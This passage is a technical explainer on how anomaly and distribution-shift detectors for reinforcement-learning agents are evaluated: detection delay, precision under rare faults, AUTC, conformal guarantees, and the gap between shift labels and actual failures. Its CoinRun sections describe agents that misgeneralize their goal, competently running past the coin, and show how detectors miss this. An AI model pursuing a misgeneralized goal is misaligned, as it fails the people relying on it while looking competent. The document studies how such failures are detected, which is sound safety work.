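| ACTI's scores | AUROC | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Individual steps | 0.929 | 2.2 steps |
| Average of the last 20 steps | 0.969 | 6.2 steps |

A simple model shows why both values rise. Suppose clean scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and a weak fault raises the average score by 1. Ranking individual steps gives an AUROC of 0.76. Averaging 20 steps divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{20}$, so AUROC is above 0.999 once the window contains only anomalous steps.

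With a threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores, the unsmoothed detector has a 26% chance of flagging each anomalous step, and its first alarm comes on about the fourth step. The 20-step average has a threshold of only 0.37, but its expected value rises by just 0.05 per step, so it takes about eight steps to reach the threshold. A stronger fault shortens this delay. If it raised every score by 8, the expected average would pass the threshold on the first step.

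ACTI gained much less than this model predicts, probably because real scores are correlated and many of its results were already close to 1. Four extra steps matter little when a joint is wearing slowly, but they may be too many for a lander just above the ground.

Another option is to raise an alarm only after several flagged steps in a row. If a detector flagged 5% of clean steps independently, requiring three in a row would produce a false alarm in about 6% of clean 500-step flights and delay the earliest possible alarm by two steps. This helps much less when false alarms cluster, as they do after smoothing.

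A delay measured in steps doesn't include the time taken to calculate the score. In the November study, ACTI took 1.7 microseconds per transition and PEDM took 222. DEXTER took between 4 and 117 milliseconds, depending on the environment. A controller that acts 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds per step, so in the slowest environment DEXTER would fall further behind with every step. Aljaafari and colleagues report that DEEDEE, with its much shorter list of statistics, needs about 600 times less computation.

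### When faults are rare

Half of the steps in a matched-time test are anomalous. In deployment, faults may be rare, and then most alarms can be false even when the false-positive rate is low.

Suppose one step in 1,000 is anomalous, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. Out of 100,000 steps, 100 are anomalous and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean steps, so only 95 of the 1,094 flagged steps, or about 9%, are anomalous. In a test with equal numbers of anomalous and clean steps, about 99% of the steps the same detector flags would be anomalous.

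The general formula, where $\pi$ is the share of steps that are anomalous, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

With one anomalous step in 1,000 and a true-positive rate of 0.95, it gives:

| False-positive rate | Clean steps flagged out of 99,900 | Share of flagged steps that are anomalous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.128 | 12,787 | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 999 | 9% |
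| 0.001 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 90% |

Even with a near-perfect FPR95 of 0.01, more than nine in ten flagged steps here would be false alarms. Neither FPR95 nor AUROC reflects this problem, because neither changes when anomalies become rarer.

Faults in RL usually affect many steps of one flight, so the same calculation is often more useful per flight than per step. Suppose one flight in 1,000 is faulty and the detector raises an alarm in 95% of faulty flights. If it also raises an alarm in 1% of clean flights, about 9% of the flights with alarms are faulty. But if each clean step has an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, more than 99% of clean 500-step flights will contain one. Only about one in 1,000 flights with alarms will then be faulty, which is about the same rate as among all flights, so an alarm would give the operator almost no information.

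Low precision can be acceptable if checking an alarm takes little effort. An operator might be willing to check eleven camera images to find one real fault, but probably wouldn't accept eleven emergency landings.

### The Area Under the Threshold Curve

A detector is easier to use if a small error in the threshold doesn't change its results much. AUROC can't show this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed the *Area Under the Threshold Curve* (AUTC) for this purpose. It requires scores between 0 and 1. They plot the false-positive rate and the miss rate at every threshold $t$ in that range and average the areas under the two curves:

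$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 \text{FPR}(t)\,dt + \int_0^1 \text{FNR}(t)\,dt\right),$$

where FNR is the false-negative rate, or miss rate. Lower is better. An AUTC of 0 means that every clean input scores 0 and every anomaly scores 1, and a detector with no separation has an AUTC of 0.5.

Their main example compares two imaginary models:

| | AUROC | FPR95, anomalies positive | AUTC |
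|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 98.5% | 7.2% | 20.9% |
| Model 2 | 99.0% | 4.0% | 27.1% |

Model 2 has the better AUROC and FPR95, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that model 1 may be preferable in practice. Model 1's clean and anomalous scores are further apart, which leaves more room for error in choosing a threshold. But with a well-chosen threshold, model 2 would make fewer errors at a 95% detection rate. The researchers do not settle whether wider separation makes detection more reliable on new anomalies.

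AUTC can also be written more simply. A clean input with a score of 0.3 is a false positive at every threshold up to 0.3, so it contributes 0.3 to the area under its curve. The area under the false-positive curve is therefore the average clean score $\bar{c}$. By the same reasoning, the area under the miss-rate curve is $1 - \bar{a}$, where $\bar{a}$ is the average anomalous score. This gives

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\bar{a} - \bar{c})}{2}.$$

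AUTC therefore measures only the gap between the two averages, which is 0.58 for model 1 and 0.46 for model 2. A detector could improve its AUTC by raising the scores of obvious anomalies from 0.8 to 1 while missing the same hidden ones.

AUTC also depends on how the scores are scaled, which is a serious problem for RL detectors because many of their scores have no natural upper limit. In the earlier eight-step example, the clean scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the anomalous scores are 3.5, 5, 6 and 7. Dividing them all by 7 gives an AUTC of 0.295, while squaring them and dividing by 49 gives 0.265. Squaring keeps the scores in the same order, so exactly the same combinations of misses and false alarms are available, even though the lower AUTC looks better.

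Converting each score to its percentile among clean scores would put all detectors on the same scale, but AUTC would then rank them exactly as AUROC does. The average clean score would be 0.5 and the average anomalous score would equal AUROC, so AUTC would be $0.75 - \text{AUROC}/2$. AUTC adds information only if the distances between the original scores are meaningful.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge the scaling problem and recommend reporting AUTC alongside both error rates at a preset threshold. They also suggest reporting the two areas separately, because a miss and a false alarm may not be equally serious.

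### What a statistical guarantee can promise

A few detectors come with a mathematical guarantee. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) offer one for the true-positive rate. They train five neural networks to compress and reconstruct the next state, given the current one. Familiar transitions should have small reconstruction errors.

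The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a method that compares a new score with a sorted list of earlier ones:

1. Run the agent in its training environment and record the reconstruction errors of all five networks.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and choose a value $\delta$ between 0 and 1.
3. Set the threshold at the error a fraction $\delta$ of the way up the list.
4. Flag a new transition if all five of its errors are at or above the threshold.

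Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a true-positive rate of $1-\delta$, assuming the list is large and representative of the errors in training.

But the list contains only errors from clean transitions. With $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is the 5th percentile of those errors, so a single network would flag about 95% of clean transitions. It would also flag at least 95% of anomalous transitions if their errors tended to be at least as large, but clean data can't confirm that assumption. Flagging 95% of all transitions at random would give the same true-positive rate, with an expected false-positive rate of 0.95.

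Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they use five networks to reduce it. If the networks' errors were independent, a clean transition would exceed the threshold on all five only $0.95^5$, or 77%, of the time. However, an anomalous transition must also exceed the threshold on all five to be detected. If its errors look like those of clean transitions, its chance of detection also falls to 77%, below the guaranteed 95%. Delayed sensor readings could produce such errors, because the networks don't receive the actions.

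The experiments don't test the guarantee directly, because the results are AUROCs, not detection rates at a chosen $\delta$. In each of four environments, Prashant and colleagues ran 1,000 unaltered episodes, 500 with disturbed actions, and 500 with altered physical parameters such as gravity. The overall AUROC ranged from 0.759 on CartPole to 0.875 on Ant, and it was 0.762 for the altered LunarLander episodes. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, catching 95% of anomalies at an AUROC of 0.762 would mean flagging about 74% of clean cases. Aljaafari and colleagues add that the method is sensitive to how well the networks model the environment and reconstruct its states.

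Clean data can be used to limit the false alarm rate. With the threshold based on 99 clean flights, a new clean flight has at most a 1% chance of triggering an alarm, whatever the distribution of the scores. This guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration flights, and only if new flights come from the same conditions, so retraining the policy would require new calibration flights. It doesn't limit missed faults, since a detector that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it. Estimating the detection rate requires recordings of faults, and the estimate applies only to faults like those recorded.

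## Unfamiliar states and harmful failures are different targets

In almost every test so far, a step counts as positive if something about the agent's situation has changed since training, whether or not the change is harmful. An operator usually wants to know whether the agent is about to fail. Mittag and colleagues similarly describe the purpose of detection as recognizing when assumptions about an agent's competence no longer hold. But OOD-RL-Bench gives steps the same labels whether the lander then crashes or lands safely.

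The two questions have four combinations of answers, and LunarLander can produce all of them:

| | The agent does well | The agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar state** | a routine landing | a hard starting push of a kind that occurred in training but that the policy never learned to handle |
| **Shifted state** | a light wind that the policy corrects for | a jammed engine that tips the lander over |

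*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) objected to the same mismatch in work on image classifiers. Most researchers in that field say their goal is to catch a classifier's mistakes, but they test against an "outlier label" that does not depend on whether the classifier was right.

### A perfect shift detector can miss failures

Suppose a test has 1,000 states:

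| | Leads to failure | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shifted** | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| **Familiar** | 40 | 460 | 500 |

A detector that gives every shifted state a score of 1 and every familiar state a score of 0 has an AUROC of 1 and an FPR95 of 0 for detecting shift. But it misses 40 of the 100 failures and flags 440 harmless states.

The detector's AUROC for failure compares each of the 100 failing states with each of the 900 harmless ones. Of the 90,000 pairs, 27,600 are in the right order, 17,600 are in the wrong order and 44,800 are tied. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of $(27{,}600 + 22{,}400)/90{,}000$, or about 0.56. FPR95 is 1, because the only threshold that catches at least 95 of the 100 failures flags every state. A flagged state leads to failure 12% of the time and an unflagged one 8% of the time, so an operator can infer very little about failure from an alarm.

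If a detector's scores varied within each group, its AUROC for failure could range from 0.31, if the failing states scored lowest in each group, to 0.80, if they scored highest. Its AUROC for shift would be 1 in both cases.

Conversely, a detector that flagged exactly the 100 failing states would have an AUROC of only 0.52 for detecting shift, so it would rank near the bottom of a standard benchmark.

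### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

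Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in the new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, in this case apparently "move right". They distinguish it from a failure of capability, such as getting stuck or running into an enemy.

Many detectors would have trouble with this failure. The agent runs and jumps as it did in training, so a dynamics model like PEDM should predict its movements about as well as before. Mittag and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in transition models, which can't detect that an agent has entered unfamiliar territory if each transition there is still predictable.

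Moving the coin doesn't always do harm, because the new position may be somewhere the agent would run through anyway. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes levels where pursuing the wrong goal can reduce the return (the total reward over an episode) from levels where it doesn't.

They also prove that the harmful levels needn't be new to the agent. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and harmful levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then falls at most $\alpha$ short of the best possible average return. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of that best return, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, it can produce this agent. A shift detector could correctly classify the harmful levels as familiar, and the agent would still fail on them.

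This is only a possibility. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it.

### When an agent asks for help

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a detector could keep the CoinRun agent from failing. At any step, the agent could ask for help, and a second agent trained on randomly placed coins would choose the action. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods that asked for help equally often.

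Five of the signals measured how unsure the agent was about its next action, for example by the probability of its preferred action. Asking for help based on these signals always earned more reward than never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin.

Two other signals came from Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a neural network to map normal inputs close to a single point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. It barely beat the five action signals when applied to the raw image, but did clearly better when applied to the agent's internal features. With the features, the agent asked for help throughout the level, but its requests had no apparent connection with seeing the coin.

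Asking at random steps worked about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the action signals. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests help because many come early, before the agent has made a mistake. The gain in reward from asking for help is therefore not evidence that a detector identified the problem.

The researchers trained two helpers directly on the test levels, which would normally be impossible, to see how much better a method could do. Both earned far more reward than any other method. The helper that received the image requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that received only the agent's internal features requested help on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges. The agent's features apparently don't represent the coin at all, which would explain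 why signals based on them missed it.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, had similar results. It compared 23 methods in 19 environments, scoring each method by the reward earned minus a penalty for each step under an expert's control. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Signals based on the agent's confidence significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments.

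### One robot arm, two ways of grading

*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the same detectors identified both shift and harm. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a box and move it to a target. The arm succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes under its training conditions. The researchers then changed the task in five ways, such as making the box 20 times heavier, and ran 100 episodes with each change. They called an episode critical if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from a height of more than 10 cm.

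For each critical episode, they worked out the last moment at which an alarm could have helped. They replayed the episode with the same starting conditions and stopped the arm one step before the fall, then two steps before, and so on until stopping prevented the fall. An alarm counted as correct only if it came by that step. The threshold was the 99th percentile of scores on clean data. The results for PEDM were:

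| Change | Critical episodes (of 100) | AUROC for shift | Critical episodes with a timely alarm | Harmless episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large | 52 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Box that moves by itself | 68 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

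The percentages match whole-number counts within each changed condition. With the large box, for example, PEDM apparently raised a timely alarm in 51 of 52 critical episodes and a false alarm in 47 of 48 harmless ones. It had detected the large box, but its alarms did not help predict which episodes would end in a fall. A test of shift detection would count all the alarms in the last column as correct, because the task had changed.

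Some of the false alarms may come from the threshold. Episodes of this task normally last 50 steps, so a detector that flagged each step independently with 1% probability would raise an alarm in about 40% of episodes even if nothing had changed.

The low rate for the moving box is partly due to the fallback. Stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 falls, so even perfect timing would have given a rate of 40%. PEDM's 29% corresponds to about 20 of those 27 falls.

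Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is "overly sensitive but not very specific" as a measure of danger. The detectors couldn't stop the arm during a run, so the results show which falls an alarm could have prevented.

### Similar shift scores, different relation to harm

In Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, an RL agent controls a simulated local power grid. The detector is a group of *critics*, neural networks that predict the future reward from a state and action. The anomaly score is how much their predictions disagree. Zhang compared it with four standard detectors on altered conditions such as sensor attacks and unusual demand:

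| Detector | AUROC for shift | FPR95 for shift | Correlation with lost reward | Correlation with extra constraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic disagreement | 0.971–0.986 | 0.058–0.078 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| KDE | 0.977 | 0.059 | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.976 | 0.060 | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.973 | 0.064 | −0.22 | 0.04 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 0.084 | −0.16 | 0.08 |

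The ranges cover critic groups of four different sizes. Constraint cost measures violations of the grid's limits, such as overloaded lines. The correlations compare how the altered episodes rank by score with how they rank by harm.

By AUROC and FPR95, KDE is about as good as critic disagreement. But among the altered episodes, KDE's scores are almost unrelated to how badly the agent does, while critic disagreement tends to be higher when the agent does worse. This is probably because the critics predict reward, so an unusual reading that doesn't affect the reward doesn't have to make them disagree. The correlations varied considerably between trained models, with standard deviations of about 0.1 for critic disagreement and 0.2 to 0.4 for the others.

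### Do common detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a different criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They accept that detectors should target distribution shift, but argue that the usual detectors for image classifiers measure something else.

Some of these detectors measure how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images. A network trained only to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart does not need to learn what separates cats from dogs. When Li and colleagues trained such a network and tested it on images of dogs, Mahalanobis distance on its features had an AUROC of 0.537.

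Other detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. A classifier can be unsure about a familiar photograph with two objects in it, and confident about an object it has never seen. On average, confidence-based detectors accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal ones.

Li and colleagues also criticize detectors that estimate how common an input is, as KDE does. The ideal score would be the ratio of an input's probability under the shifted conditions to its probability under the clean ones, but the shifted conditions are unknown. Even with a perfect model of the clean readings, a detector has to treat unusually high and low values alike. In the earlier example of a score shifted by two standard deviations, this reduced AUROC to 0.86, from 0.92 when only high values counted as anomalous.

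How much of this applies to RL depends on the detector's input. The argument about features applies well to detectors that use the agent's own network. A CoinRun agent whose training didn't require it to represent the coin is like a classifier whose training didn't require it to tell cats from dogs. The argument about confidence also applies, since a policy may give similar probabilities to two equally good actions in a familiar state.

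It applies less to detectors fitted directly to states or transitions, such as PEDM or Mahalanobis distance on the lander's eight readings, because training for reward has not removed information from their inputs. PEDM still measures only whether the next state was hard to predict. The argument about density applies unchanged to KDE in RL.

Li and colleagues also expect disagreement between models to become less useful for detection as clean data increases. Zhang's critics detected shift well, but Zhang did not report how well they detected it with more training data.

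If the goal is to detect failures rather than distribution shift, the agent's uncertainty may be a better signal. When Jaeger and colleagues scored detectors on how well they caught a classifier's mistakes, the classifier's plain confidence did best overall. But this approach can miss failures, as in CoinRun, where the agent usually ran past the coin without any sign of uncertainty.

### The case for shift alarms

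A shift detector needs no recordings of failures, which can be dangerous or expensive to collect. A detector trained on recorded crashes may also miss a new kind of crash. A shift can also be detectable before it causes any damage. Haider and colleagues fitted PEDM only to episodes from the training conditions, yet it gave a timely warning of nearly every fall with the large box.

They also explain that a shift detector could support a safety argument by keeping the agent within conditions like those of training, where evidence of safe behavior in training still applies.

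This argument is strongest when the agent is reliable in familiar conditions. The robot arm had no critical episodes in 100 under its training conditions, although the true rate could be about 3%. Under the changed conditions, it had 198 in 500. A perfect shift detector would have flagged every critical episode, along with 302 harmless ones, which may be acceptable if unnecessary alarms do little harm. In the 1,000-state example, by contrast, 40% of the failures happen in familiar states, where a shift alarm cannot help.

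Some systems check for danger directly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, describes one that calculates which states an RL controller could reach in the near future and hands control to a safety controller if any are unsafe. This check needs no examples of failure either, but it needs a model of how the system moves and a definition of "unsafe".

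### Labeling states by failure

The formulas for AUROC and FPR95 stay the same when a detector is graded against failure, and only the labels change. Failure labels are hard to get because a failure may come many steps after the state that led to it and may depend on chance.

One option is to label a state by lost return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use *regret*, the difference between the best achievable expected return and the agent's own:

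$$G(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi') - V(\pi),$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. A low return isn't enough by itself, because no policy could land with every engine dead. Zhang's labels work in a similar way. A state counts as critical if the agent earns much less reward, or incurs much more constraint cost, than a reference policy would from the same state.

The reference policy takes the most work, since finding a near-optimal policy for every altered condition can be as hard as the original training problem. Estimating the agent's own results also takes many runs. If the agent fails from a certain state 10% of the time, 100 runs from that state give a standard error of 3 percentage points. Labeling 1,000 states this precisely would take 100,000 runs, which is practical only in a simulator.

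Constraint violations are easier to record because they don't require a reference policy. But they cover only the harms someone thought to define, and a CoinRun agent that misses the coin might not break any rule. The two kinds of label can also conflict. With the heavy box, the robot arm completed its task in 82 episodes, but 30 episodes were critical, so at least 12 were both successful and critical.

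Jaeger and colleagues recommend a metric based on the *risk-coverage curve*, which shows how the error rate among the cases left to the classifier changes with the threshold. The area under the curve summarizes all thresholds. In the 1,000-state example, the agent fails in 10% of states if it keeps control throughout. If the perfect shift detector hands over the 500 shifted states, the agent still fails in 8% of the other 500. A perfect failure detector would hand over only the 100 states where the agent fails, leaving no failures in the other 900. In RL the curve is only a rough guide, because a handover also changes which states come next.

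### Measuring outcomes after an intervention

The most direct test lets the detector trigger a real response and measures the outcome. *SafeLoop* (2026), a study of robots that act on camera images and written instructions, reports the success rate and how often the robot enters a hazardous state per 1,000 steps. Both measures are needed because a version that stopped whenever it detected a risk almost never completed a task.

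These results depend on the fallback as well as the detector. *SafeExplorer* (2026) tested recovery controllers that take over from an agent during training. When the controller was too weak, a simulated walker fell about three times as often as it did without one. A good detector paired with such a controller would look harmful, so *SafeExplorer* recommends testing the recovery controller by itself first.

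Outcome tests also take many runs, because each intervention changes the rest of the episode in ways that recorded data can't show. Danesh and colleagues ran 1,600 episodes at each of six penalties for expert help, or 9,600 per method. The ranking of methods can depend on these penalties, so a researcher has to decide how heavily to penalize expert help relative to a failure.

Zhang's power-grid study did hand control to a conventional optimization program when the critics disagreed too much. The threshold was set so that 90% of the critical states reserved for calibration scored above it. The optimizer took over in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost in critical states. With a higher threshold, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of that excess.

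As in CoinRun, random handovers are a useful comparison. If the optimizer removed all the excess cost in every episode it took over, handing it a random 75.8% of episodes would remove 75.8% of the excess on average. By that estimate, choosing episodes with the detector rather than at random accounts for about 18 percentage points of the 94.0% reduction at the lower threshold and about 27 points of the 88.0% reduction at the higher one.
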